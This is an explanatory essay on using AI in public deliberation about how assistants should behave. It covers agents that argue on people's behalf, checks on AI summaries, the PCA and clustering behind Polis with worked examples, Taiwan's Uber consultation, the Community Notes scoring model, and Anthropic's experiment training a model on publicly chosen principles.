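The assembly used language models after people had debated with one another, and both experts and participants saw the result before the vote. This is a sensible order, and the assembly is among the few cases in which such a process led directly to a binding decision. However, the 85% support was for a package, so it doesn't show how popular each proposal was. Someone who liked the labels but disliked the compensation rule had to weigh one against the other. The topic also made agreement easier because hardly anyone favours fraud, and a question such as how an assistant should talk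 about abortion would be a harder test.

### Agents that deliberate for people

All these methods take up people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediation speeds up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. An AI agent that argues on a person's behalf could save them most of that effort. It could also join discussions that the person can't, such as those involving a company's confidential information.

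In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) first had agents represent simulated people and write policies for governing swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, which is worrying for a method meant to represent people who disagree. The researchers then switched to dividing a budget among four priorities, a task in which one side's gain is another's loss. On privacy, for example, the options included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data.

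They then recruited 746 Americans, who each tried three procedures in random order. In one, an agent interviewed the participant and argued for them in a discussion with four other agents, which played invented people. In another, participants joined the discussion themselves. In the baseline, a single model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget, using mock interviews to stand in for the other people.

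Participants liked speaking for themselves best and the single model least. The study's main reported result is that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between those two procedures and 82% of the gap in fairness, based on questionnaires people filled in after each procedure. The same calculation on the study's other two measures gives results less favorable to the agents. Differences are in standard deviations.

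| Measure | Taking part in person, compared with the single model | Agent, compared with the single model | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness questionnaire | +0.30 | +0.25 | 82% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | +0.38 | +0.26 | 68% |
| Side-by-side rating at the end | +0.57 | +0.33 | 58% |
| Ratings during the procedure | +0.20 | +0.08 | 40% |

People who took part in person were each the only human among AI agents, and some found it hard to keep up. The researchers also asked participants to compare having an agent with a discussion among humans. Opinion split evenly, but the study included no discussion among humans, so participants had only tried the agent.

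Participants mostly thought their agent had represented them accurately. Their views on its accuracy explained almost none of their preference for speaking in person, so making agents more faithful might not remove that preference. One participant complained of having no agency in the discussion, and another felt the other agents had steamrolled theirs.

In a separate experiment, Anthis and colleagues looked at which agents get their way. They ran 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people and measured how close the final budget came to what each person had wanted. The similarity score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets. If a person wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settled on 25 for each priority, the differences add up to 40 and the score is 80.

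An agent had more influence if its instructions were to write longer messages or cooperate less. Asking for specific numbers and speaking later in the round also helped. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. The people were simulated, so the experiment can't show how many real people would exploit this. But anyone running such a process outside a simulation would need to give everyone the same model and length limits, or people who are good at writing instructions for an AI would get more of what they want. In the study with real people, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

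Audrey Tang's more basic objection is that having chatbots deliberate for us is like sending robots to the gym to lift our weights. The policies may be good, Tang argues, but people lose the habit of listening to each other. The study gives this a little support. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after speaking for themselves and 13.9 after an agent spoke for them. The difference is statistically significant but small, and one short online session can't reveal much about habits that take years to form or lose.

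### When the AI's wording replaces the participant's

In most of these methods, an AI puts people's views into its own words. The simplest safeguard is to ask people whether the AI described their views correctly. Moral Graph Elicitation lets participants edit their cards, and the Habermas Machine invites them to criticize the draft. The percentages published from the 80,508 interviews are based on Claude's interpretation of what people said.

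Bakker and colleagues tested whether their model was using people's opinions. For some statements, they left one or two group members' paragraphs out of the model's input without telling anyone. If the model had been writing agreeable generalities, the excluded members should have liked the statements as much as everyone else. They thought the statements were about equally well written but agreed with them less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, which suggests the model was using the group's opinions. But because the excluded members still agreed almost as strongly as the rest, a high rating from someone is weak evidence that a statement represents them.

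Tessler and colleagues measured how much weight the group statements gave to minority opinions. They used another model to place each opinion and each group statement on a line between the two sides of the question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first drafts gave their position a proportional weight of 0.29. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. This is good evidence that the machine doesn't simply side with the majority. It is weaker evidence that the statements reflect people's reasons, because a statement can sit at the right point on the line and still leave out the argument that a participant cared about most.

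Summaries of many contributions are harder to check because no participant can read everything. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* introduces a dataset of opinions from 3,000 people on ten questions, with judgements of AI summaries by 4,500 people. The paper warns that models may under-represent minority views, and that the order in which a model receives the opinions can bias its summary. Developers often have another model grade the summaries, but the paper reports that these grades match human judgements only weakly.

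Small, Vendrov and colleagues considered the same problem for Polis in *Opportunities and risks of LLMs for scalable deliberation with Polis* (2023). In pilot experiments, they used Claude to help with tasks such as summarising conversations. They found the summaries promising, but the results suffered because the model could read only a limited amount of text at a time. Newer models can read far more at once, so this limit matters less now. Polis summaries are also easier to check than interview summaries, because the original votes remain. Anyone with the vote matrix can count the votes to test a claim such as "most participants want an assistant to give both sides of a political question".

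## How does principal component analysis turn votes into a map of opinion?

Counting the votes on a Polis statement shows how much support it has, but not which views tend to go together. People who want an assistant to give its political opinions may also want it to make jokes, or the two views may be unrelated. With 100 statements, there are 4,950 pairs to compare. Polis uses principal component analysis (PCA) to condense these comparisons into a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike appear close together. It then divides the people on the map into opinion groups.

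### From votes to numbers

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure in which a moderator writes a prompt, can add opening statements, and can remove unclear or off-topic statements. The software records each agree vote as +1, each disagree vote as −1 and each pass as 0.

Polis fills each blank in the vote matrix with the average of the votes cast on that statement. If 60 people agree, 20 disagree and 20 pass, the average is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4, so anyone who never saw the statement gets 0.4. Polis leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements, because they would clump together in the middle of the map. Small and colleagues call this threshold somewhat arbitrary and say they chose it from experience.

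Next, the software centres the data by subtracting each column's average from every entry in that column. In the example, an agree vote becomes 0.6, a disagree vote becomes −1.4, and the filled-in blanks become 0. Disagreeing with a popular statement therefore moves a person much further from the middle than agreeing with it does. If everyone agrees with a statement, every entry in its column becomes 0.

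### An example with eight people

Suppose eight people vote on four statements about how an assistant should behave:

- S1: It should refuse to help plan a murder.
- S2: It should give its own political opinions when a user asks.
- S3: It should keep its political opinions to itself.
- S4: It should make jokes.

| People | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 and 4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
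| 5 and 6 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 7 and 8 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Polis would drop all eight people because they voted on too few statements, but the arithmetic is the same for thousands of people. The average for S1 is 1, so centring turns that column into zeros. The other three averages are already 0, so those columns don't change.

PCA starts from the covariance of each pair of statements. Covariance is positive if people who voted above the average on one statement tended to do so on the other, negative if they tended to vote below it, and zero if there is no such tendency in either direction. With *n* people, and *xᵢⱼ* for person *i*'s centred vote on statement *j*, the formula is:

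cov(j, k) = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼ xᵢₖ

For S2 and S3, every person's two votes multiply to −1, so the covariance is −1. For S2 and S4, four people's votes multiply to +1 and four people's to −1, which gives 0. The covariance of a statement with itself is its variance, a measure of how much people differ on it. All the results together make up the covariance matrix *C*:

| | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
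| S1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| S3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| S4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A principal component gives every statement a weight, called its loading. To find a person's position on the component, the software multiplies each of their centred votes by that statement's loading and adds up the results. The squares of the loadings must add up to 1, because otherwise larger loadings would spread people out without adding information about them.

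If *u* is the list of loadings, the variance of people's positions is uᵀCu. PCA looks for the *u* that makes this as large as possible, and the answer is always an eigenvector of *C*. Multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix usually changes their proportions. An eigenvector is a list whose proportions stay the same, so that the matrix only multiplies it by a single number λ, its eigenvalue:

Cu = λu

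Each eigenvalue is also the variance of people's positions along its eigenvector, because uᵀCu = λuᵀu = λ. The first component is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second is the direction with the largest variance among those at right angles to the first.

Polis finds eigenvectors by power iteration, which means repeatedly multiplying a starting list by *C*. In the example, starting from (1, 1, 0, 1) gives (0, 1, −1, 1), then (0, 2, −2, 1), then (0, 4, −4, 1). The part that contrasts S2 with S3 doubles each time while the S4 part stays the same, so the list's proportions approach (0, 1, −1, 0). When new votes arrive, Polis starts from the previous answer, which is usually close to the new one.

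The first component is (0, 0.71, −0.71, 0), with an eigenvalue of 2, and the second is (0, 0, 0, 1), with an eigenvalue of 1. Both are scaled so that their squared loadings add up to 1. The other two eigenvalues are 0. Each component's share of the variation is its eigenvalue divided by the total, 3, so the political component accounts for two thirds and the one about jokes for one third. S1, which all eight people support, has a loading of 0 on both.

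People 1 to 4 are at 1.41 on the first component, and people 5 to 8 are at −1.41. On the second component, everyone is at 1 or −1. The map is a rectangle with two people at each corner. Either side could be the positive one, because reversing all the signs in a component gives an equally good answer.

These shares depend on which statements are in the table. Politics comes first in the example partly because two statements are about politics and only one is about jokes. If someone submitted a reworded copy of S4 and everyone voted on it as they had on S4, the two components would tie, with eigenvalues of 2 each. A third version would make jokes the first component, even though nobody had changed their mind. A large component can mean that people divide the same way on many different questions, or that participants submitted the same question many times.

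The calculation isn't specific to opinions. *Application of kernel principal component analysis for optical vector atomic magnetometry* describes the same calculation for spectra, and *Data Mining Methods for Omics and Knowledge of Crude Medicinal Plants* presents it as a tool for biological data. Polis doesn't analyse the wording of statements, so it worked in Traditional Chinese without changes. People have to work out what a component is about by reading the statements with large loadings.

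### From positions to opinion groups

Filled-in blanks become 0 after centring, so people who voted on only a few statements end up too close to the middle. Polis partly corrects this by multiplying each person's position by √(C/Cₚ), where *C* is now the number of statements and *Cₚ* is the number that person voted on. For someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements, the multiplier is √(100/25) = 2. Small and colleagues found that multiplying by C/Cₚ without the square root moved people too far early in a conversation, and they describe the whole correction as somewhat ad hoc.

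The software then uses k-means clustering to look for groups. This method starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis first makes 100 small clusters, mainly so that it sends less data when the map changes, and then combines them into two to five opinion groups.

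Polis uses the silhouette coefficient to choose the number of groups. For each point, let *a* be the average distance to the others in its group and *b* the average distance to those in the nearest other group. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, the score is 0.75. A score near 0 means the point lies on the border between groups. Polis picks the number of groups with the highest average score, but changes the number on the screen only after the new one has had the highest average four times in a row.

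The software always divides people into at least two groups. Even if opinion varied smoothly from one extreme to the other, k-means would draw a border somewhere, and people just either side of it would have more in common with each other than with those at the far ends of their own groups. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind the software, acknowledges in *Opinion Groups* that there is no single right way to find groups and that k-means can detect only a limited range of patterns, but it values the method for being predictable and easy to interpret.

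Finally, Polis picks out statements that distinguish each group. It estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement as (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes), which gives one half when nobody has voted. If 40 of a group's 48 votes on a statement are agree votes, the estimate is 41/50, or 0.82. If 19 of the 98 votes outside the group are agree votes, the estimate for everyone else is 20/100, or 0.20. Members are about four times as likely to agree as everyone else, so Polis would probably show this statement as typical of the group, after checking that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Group-aware consensus uses the same estimates to look for statements that all the groups support.

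### Older maps of countries and legislators

Karl Pearson described PCA in 1901, and social scientists were using related methods to map opinion long before Polis. Small and colleagues compare their approach to a map of the world's values and to a method for placing members of the US Congress from left to right.

The values map places whole countries. In *Changing Mass Priorities*, Inglehart and Welzel (2010) averaged each country's answers from surveys of national samples, then used factor analysis, a close relative of PCA, to reduce ten measures to two dimensions. The questions include how proud people are of their nationality and whether abortion can be justified. According to *World Value Survey Data*, the method also rotates the axes so that each question counts mainly towards one of them, which makes the axes easier to interpret.

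One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic security and conformity, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. Together they account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on the ten measures. In an earlier analysis of 43 societies that covered many more questions, the figure was over half. Countries keep their relative positions from one round of surveys to the next, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.95, so the map reflects lasting differences between them.

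Averaging each country's answers removes the disagreement inside that country before the analysis begins, so the 70% doesn't measure how well two dimensions describe individual people. Inglehart and Welzel defend averages by pointing out that the typical spread within a country covers a tiny part of the map. University-educated Americans, for instance, are 2.5 times as far from university-educated Germans as they are from other Americans. This is a good reason to compare countries by their averages, but a developer asking Americans how a model should behave needs to know how Americans differ from one another.

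The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) makes a much bolder claim, that human belief systems "boil down to these two major dimensions". It also describes the movement of countries towards secular and self-expression values as moral progress. The surveys can show that countries have moved in that direction, but whether this is progress is a moral question that principal component analysis can't settle.

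Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed NOMINATE, the method for Congress, in the 1980s. It uses the votes of individual members and, unlike PCA, starts from a theory of how legislators vote. As Everson, Valelly and colleagues (2016) explain in *NOMINATE and American Political Development*, each member has an ideal point, the outcome they would like best. The closer a bill's outcome is to that point, compared with the outcome if the bill fails, the more likely the member is to vote yes. The software looks for the positions that make the recorded votes most probable. It leaves out any vote on which the minority was smaller than 2.5%, since nearly unanimous votes give very little information about how members differ.

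Two dimensions describe voting in Congress well. *"Common Space" DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors* (Carroll, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) fits a two-dimensional model to the 92,182 usable votes out of 102,806 held between 1789 and 2014. The model correctly classified 87.2% of almost 17 million individual choices. Because many votes are lopsided, simply guessing that everyone voted with the majority would also be right often, about 66% of the time, as the paper's statistics imply. The model removes about 62% of the errors this guess would make.

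According to Voteview's *About the project*, the main dimension through most of American history has run from liberal to conservative. The second has reflected divisions within the parties over issues such as slavery, currency and civil rights. Everson and colleagues report that some scholars found it implausible that so few dimensions could cover everything Congress votes on, but that the debate about using the scores died down because rival methods produced very similar scores.

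A model that fits the votes well overall can still put particular people in the wrong place. The "Squad" was a group of six outspoken progressives in the House, including Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. In *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress* (2026), Fowler and Lewis found that a standard model ranked them between 56th and 187th most liberal in the 2021–22 Congress. The six sometimes voted against their own party's bills, apparently because the bills didn't go far enough, which made them look more moderate in the model. When the model was changed to allow for protest votes, the six were among the seven most liberal members. Such votes make up only about 1% to 3% of the total, according to UChicago News' *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds*. Adding more dimensions to the standard model did not fix the problem.

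The same thing can happen on Polis. Someone who finds medical warnings patronising and someone who thinks an assistant should never give medical advice may both vote against adding a warning, and both votes become −1. Their votes on other statements may separate them, but only if somebody has submitted statements on which they would vote differently.

### The Uber consultation in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis was in Taiwan in the summer of 2015, when the government was deciding how to regulate Uber. vTaiwan, a public consultation process that volunteer programmers helped build, invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the general public to take part. Facebook advertisements brought in more people from different regions. In *UberX 自用車載客*, vTaiwan told participants that the aim was to find the range of groups and the opinions they shared, not to count heads.

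Nearly 2,000 people took part and submitted close to 200 statements, according to Small and colleagues. Moderators removed about half the statements because they were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. After Polis dropped people who had cast fewer than seven votes, the analysis covered 1,238 people and 98 statements.

The first component accounted for 22% of the variation and separated supporters of Uber from opponents. This is less than the two thirds in the eight-person example, but far more than the 1% or so that each component would account for if votes on the 98 statements were unrelated and equally varied. Votes on many of the statements were clearly related to attitudes to Uber. The second component accounted for 6.2% and seemed to reflect views on regulation in general. Small and colleagues attribute the drop to most people supporting regulation, which left less disagreement for the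 component to capture.

The map therefore left out about 72% of the variation. That variation also did not affect the opinion groups, because Polis forms them only from people's positions on the two-dimensional map. Polis found one group that supported Uber and one that opposed it.

Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, doubted that opinion was so neatly divided. They obtained daily records of the consultation and found that Polis had sorted participants into four groups on the first official day of voting, three on the second and two by the third. The published map also looked to them like one broad spectrum, without an obvious gap between the groups. The organisers may have encouraged a division into two by asking whether UberX had to obey the same laws as taxi companies, which is a yes-or-no question.

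When Moats and Tseng drew their own diagrams linking people to the statements they agreed with, many statements had supporters in both groups. Their method ignores disagree votes, as they acknowledge, so it may understate the conflict. The fall from four groups to two could also mean only that the grouping became clearer as more votes came in. But their point about the spectrum is strong. The 22% is good evidence that Uber was the main disagreement, but much weaker evidence that Taiwan contained two separate camps.

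Uber published its own interpretation of the votes. Among participants who had used the service, 81% agreed with one statement about safety, compared with 34% of those who hadn't. The company concluded that non-users had misunderstandings and that it should publicise its safety features better. This conclusion suited Uber, but we can't tell from the votes which group was better informed. Some people may have avoided the service because they felt unsafe in a stranger's car.

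The statements with the broadest support were more useful to the government than the split between the two groups. Nearly everyone wanted Uber drivers to carry liability insurance, and both groups considered safety a top priority. The wording of a statement mattered a lot. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but they didn't dispute that taxi services could improve. Many people agreed with a statement that the government should face the challenge from Uber while improving how it supervised taxis, so that passengers could expect the same quality from both.

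The organisers found the points of agreement by looking at how many people in each group agreed with each statement, a separate calculation from the one that produced the components. These points helped set the agenda for a public meeting that the organisers streamed live on 27 August 2015, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. Moats and Tseng report that the Ministry of Transportation later revised several clauses of the relevant rules.

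## Do principal components show what people share or what divides them?

The organisers of the Uber consultation had to look for agreement separately because principal components describe how people differ. Before PCA begins, the software subtracts each statement's average response, which removes whatever everyone agrees on. The averages still show that agreement, but a developer who searches the components for shared values will mostly find disputes.

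### What centring removes

In the example with eight people, centring reduced every S1 score to zero because all eight agreed that an assistant should refuse to help plan a murder. If all eight had wanted the assistant to help, the average would have been −1 instead of 1, but centring would still have produced zeros, and the components would have been the same.

Statements with nearly unanimous support likewise have little effect on the components. If a share *p* of people agree with a statement and the rest disagree, its variance is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 for an even split, 0.36 when 90% agree and 0.04 when 99% agree. PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, so a popular statement affects the map mainly through the few people who reject it. In the Uber consultation, the small component that seemed to reflect views on regulation showed how people differed on the subject, while their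 shared support for regulation appeared in the averages.

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, explains that PCA on Polis picks the flat map that minimises the total squared distance between people's full voting records and their positions on the map. Grossi considers it an open question whether democratic principles can justify this aim, and adds that PCA isn't designed for votes with only two possible answers. The aim seems reasonable for showing how people differ, but it doesn't favour statements that everyone supports.

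A small loading doesn't show that people agree on a statement, either. S4, on whether the assistant should make jokes, has a loading of 0 on the first component, just like S1, but people split evenly on S4, and that split shows up on the second component. In a real conversation with 100 statements, a divisive statement may be nearly unrelated to both components on the map, and its loadings will then look much like those of a statement that everyone supports.

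Principal components show which views people on the same side share. The loadings of 0.71 on S2 and −0.71 on S3 reflect that people who want to hear the assistant's political opinions also disagree that it should keep them to itself. A developer may well want to know which views go together, but half the participants disagree with the other half about these views.

### Group-aware consensus

Polis looks for agreement in a second step, after it has divided people into opinion groups. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement, using the same formula as for the statements that distinguish a group. It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. With *A(g, c)* for the number of agree votes from group *g* on statement *c*, and *N(g, c)* for all the group's votes on it, including passes, the score is:

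C(c) = Π_g [(1 + A(g, c)) / (2 + N(g, c))]

Suppose the software splits the eight people along the first component, with people 1 to 4 in one group and 5 to 8 in the other. All four members of each group agree with S1, so each group's estimate is 5/6 and the score is 25/36, or 0.69. Half of each group agrees with S4, so it scores 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.25. The groups take opposite sides on S2 and on S3, so each of these statements scores 5/6 × 1/6, or 0.14. S1 therefore scores highest, although PCA gave it no weight.

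Multiplying the estimates keeps a large group from outvoting a small one. In a conversation with one group of 80 people and another of 20, two statements with 80 supporters each would tie in a simple count. But a statement supported by 80% of each group scores 0.61, while one that everyone in the large group supports and everyone in the small group opposes scores 0.04. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the measure is more likely to favour an option with 70% to 80% support in every group than one that a couple of large groups push through.

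The score depends heavily on the number of groups. On the map of the eight people, each corner has two people at exactly the same point, so the silhouette rule would give four groups instead of two.

| Statement | Average vote | Loading on the first component | Consensus with two groups | Consensus with four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: refuse to help plan a murder | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
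| S2: give political opinions | 0 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| S3: keep political opinions to itself | 0 | −0.71 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| S4: make jokes | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Support for S1 is still unanimous, but its score has fallen by more than half. The tiny groups exaggerate the effect, because an estimate from two votes can't rise above 3/4. With 800 people voting in the same pattern, S1 would score 0.995 with two groups and 0.98 with four. Polis also wouldn't divide eight people into four groups. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, found from the source code that Polis allows more groups only as a conversation grows.

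In large conversations, the number of groups still affects the score of any statement with less than unanimous support. A statement that 85% of every group agrees with scores 0.72 if there are two groups and 0.44 if there are five. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean 71% support in each of two groups or 87% in each of five. Taking the square root of the score for two groups, the cube root for three, and so on would remove this effect.

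Gelauff collected the votes from 119 Polis conversations and found that the number of groups is less settled than published reports suggest. Polis had reported two groups in about three quarters of the conversations with a recorded number, and five in under 3%. As votes come in, the software updates its earlier grouping instead of starting over, so the result depends partly on the order in which they arrive. When Gelauff grouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups stayed the same in 70 of 112 conversations, rose in 33 and fell in 9. Gelauff doesn't claim the new numbers are more correct, but anyone who applies a fixed cut-off to the score, as Anthropic's experiment did to choose principles for training, might accept a different list after regrouping the same votes.

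The grouping can also change which of two statements scores higher. Suppose 200 people vote on two rules for an assistant. Rule X has 80% support in every group. Rule Y has 95% support outside a bloc of 20 people, only four of whom agree with it. For simplicity, this example leaves out the 1 and the 2 in the formula, so a rule's score is the product of its support in each group. If Polis forms two groups of 100, with the whole bloc in one, Y has 95% support in one group and 80% in the other. It scores 0.76, and X scores 0.64. If the bloc becomes a third group, Y's score falls to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.18, and X ranks higher with 0.51.

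The Computational Democracy Project says the measure is meant partly to let a small, united group hold down a score, and acknowledges that scores can vary significantly with the choice of groups. A minority has this power only if the software identifies it as a group. People who differ from everyone else on a question the map doesn't capture may be scattered among the groups and have little effect on the score.

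Wording also affects the score, because the score measures agreement with a sentence. If S1 had read "It should help plan a murder", all eight people would have voted against it and it would have scored 1/6 × 1/6 = 0.03, even though they shared the value just as fully. Running the same calculation on disagree votes would detect that shared value.

### PCA without centring

PCA can pick up agreement directly if the software skips the centring step. Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, sets out how the two versions are related. Let *M* be the matrix that results from applying the covariance formula to the raw votes, and let μ be the list of averages. Then:

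C = M − μμᵀ

The subtracted term contains the product of every pair of averages. In the eight-person example, μ is (1, 0, 0, 0), so *M* differs from *C* only in S1's diagonal entry, which is 1 instead of 0. In *M*, S1 therefore has its own component with an eigenvalue of 1, tied with the component about jokes. The political component still comes first, with an eigenvalue of 2.

Suppose two more statements are added that all eight people support, such as that the assistant should refuse to help poison a reservoir and that it should refuse to help kidnap a child. The three unanimous statements form a single component with loadings of 0.58 each and an eigenvalue of 3, which ranks it ahead of the political component. Everyone's position on this component is 1.73, so it doesn't distinguish between people, and its only nonzero loadings are on the statements they all support.

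In this example, a principal component does describe shared values, but it comes first only because of the choice of statements. With one extra unanimous statement instead of two, it would have tied with the political component. A moderator could make agreement look like the main feature of public opinion by adding a few more statements about crimes that everyone condemns.

Ordinary Polis data would probably produce a strong component of this kind anyway. Gelauff found that about 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. Most statements therefore have a positive average vote, and without centring, the leading component would tend to point in the direction of these averages. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) calls it a folk theorem that the leading uncentred direction nearly matches the averages when they are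 large. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) reports that the two were nearly aligned in its own data.

Without centring, the leading principal component doesn't have to match the average votes. *Large Signal Libraries* (2026), a paper about financial signals, gives the exact conditions under which the two match. Variation along the direction of the averages must be uncorrelated with variation at right angles to it, and that direction must account for more of the total sum of squares than any other. Votes can easily break the first condition. Suppose support counts as 1 and rejection as −1, and all eight people support one statement while six support another and two reject it. The averages are then 1 and 0.5. The uncentred matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, so its leading component gives both statements a loading of 0.71. The averages reflect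 the fact that a quarter of the people rejected the second statement, but the equal loadings don't.

The way the software records votes also matters. Grossi writes approval as 1 and disapproval as 0, while Polis uses +1 and −1. With centring, this change halves every number and leaves the components the same. Without centring, the 0 and 1 coding gives the original four statements a leading component with loadings of 0.74 on S1, 0.43 on S4 and 0.37 on both S2 and S3. S2 and S3 contradict each other, and no one in the example agrees with both, but the component looks like a shared outlook because all its loadings are positive. For a developer who wants to know what people share, uncentred PCA seems to be a roundabout and less reliable way of reading the averages.

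### The Community Notes model

The weakness of a plain average is that it depends on who voted. The social network X faces this problem in Community Notes, its system for adding context to misleading posts. Users write notes, other users rate them, and X aims to publish the notes that people of different political views find helpful. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) uses the term "bridging-based ranking" for selecting posts with high approval across diverse groups, and counts Polis's score as an example. To do this, Polis sorts people into separate groups, while Community Notes places each person along a line.

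The model appeared in *Birdwatch* (2022), under the system's original name. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*, where 0 means unhelpful and 1 means helpful:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

In this formula, μ is the general level of ratings, and *iᵤ* is higher for users who tend to rate everything as helpful. The numbers *fᵤ* and *fₙ* are the positions of the user and the note on the line of viewpoints. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The note's intercept, *iₙ*, measures approval that neither lenient raters nor a matching viewpoint can explain. The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, so users don't have to state their politics.

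Suppose μ is 0.2, the raters are neither lenient nor strict, and each has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. One note has an intercept of 0.2 and a viewpoint of 0.4, so the model predicts a rating of 0.8 from raters at +1 and 0 from raters at −1. If 90% of the raters are at +1, the note's average predicted rating is 0.72. Another note has an intercept of 0.45 and a viewpoint of 0, so the model predicts 0.65 from everyone. The partisan note has the higher average despite its lower intercept.

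X would publish only the note with the intercept of 0.45. Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that the main scorer requires an intercept of at least 0.40, a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and some further checks. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same 0.40 cut-off and says a note counts as unhelpful at −0.08 or below. The 2022 paper *Birdwatch* used the same two values.

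The product *fᵤfₙ* acts as one principal component, and the intercept replaces the averages that centring subtracts. Community Notes estimates the two together, so it can correct the intercept for the viewpoints of the people who rated the note. It then bases publication mainly on the intercept. X therefore measures agreement with the intercept and uses the product, which captures what divides raters, to adjust that measure.

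The intercept also depends on how many people have rated a note. The software penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large viewpoints, which makes it attribute support to viewpoint where it can. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty works like adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. If *r̄* is the average approval left over after the other terms and *k* is the number of ratings, then:

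iₙ = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

A note with nine ratings needs an *r̄* of about 0.80 to reach 0.40, while one with 90 ratings needs only 0.44. This guards against publishing a note based on a few friends' votes, but it also holds back notes that few people have rated yet. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 unpublished notes that failed only the intercept test. About a third would pass if they received enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Since late 2025, X has used an additional scorer that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

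Using this model on votes about how an assistant should behave would avoid the choice between two groups and five, but it would require other choices, including the size of the penalties and the number of viewpoint dimensions. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X uses one dimension to avoid fitting noise and expects to add more as its data grow. With one dimension, "across viewpoints" means only across the main divide. If that divide is political, a principle could have a high intercept even if most of the people who reject it belong to one religious minority, provided the minority is small and spread evenly along the political dimension.

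### What PCA adds to counting votes

"A principal-component approach to shared values" accurately describes Polis if it refers to the whole procedure. PCA finds the main disagreements, and the software uses them to form groups, then uses group-aware consensus to look for statements with support in every group. The description is wrong if it means that the components themselves are the shared values. That is possible only if the data are not centred and the set of statements is suitable.

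How much PCA adds depends on how popular a statement is. If 97% of participants agree with a principle, the dissenters can't be a majority in any group with more than 6% of the participants, so counting votes works almost as well as PCA. At 80%, the dissenters could be scattered among people who otherwise agree with the majority, or they could make up an entire camp of one fifth of the public. A developer who accepts principles with 80% support needs to tell these cases apart, and PCA can help if the camp's disagreement is large enough to appear on the map.

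## What happened when a model was trained on publicly chosen principles?

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used group-aware consensus to choose principles from a public vote, and Anthropic trained a small language model on them. They believed it was the first language model to learn from principles supplied by the public. Anthropic's full paper, by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, followed in 2024. The model trained on the public's principles performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's own and showed less social bias, but the researchers had no direct way to measure whether it followed the principles people had voted for.

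### Gathering the statements

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and geography. It could not balance the sample by race. The researchers invited people who mentioned generative AI when asked what they had recently read about and discussed with friends or family. They didn't expect this to bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT have never read an article about it or discussed it with friends or family, so the screen was stricter than that figure suggests.

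Participants used a modified version of Polis and had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. In pilots without examples, people had been unsure what to propose, so the researchers supplied 21 seed statements. Seven drew on the constitution Anthropic was then using for Claude. Others were deliberately contentious, such as the statement that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities.

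Anthropic thinks the seed statements are unlikely to have made a material difference, since only the first few voters were likely to see them instead of other people's statements. There is some reason to doubt this, because nine of the 21 seeds reached the final list, alone or merged with similar statements, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. They include the statements against threatening language and against endorsing torture. The researchers wrote these statements, though participants voted for them and might have proposed most of the ideas anyway.

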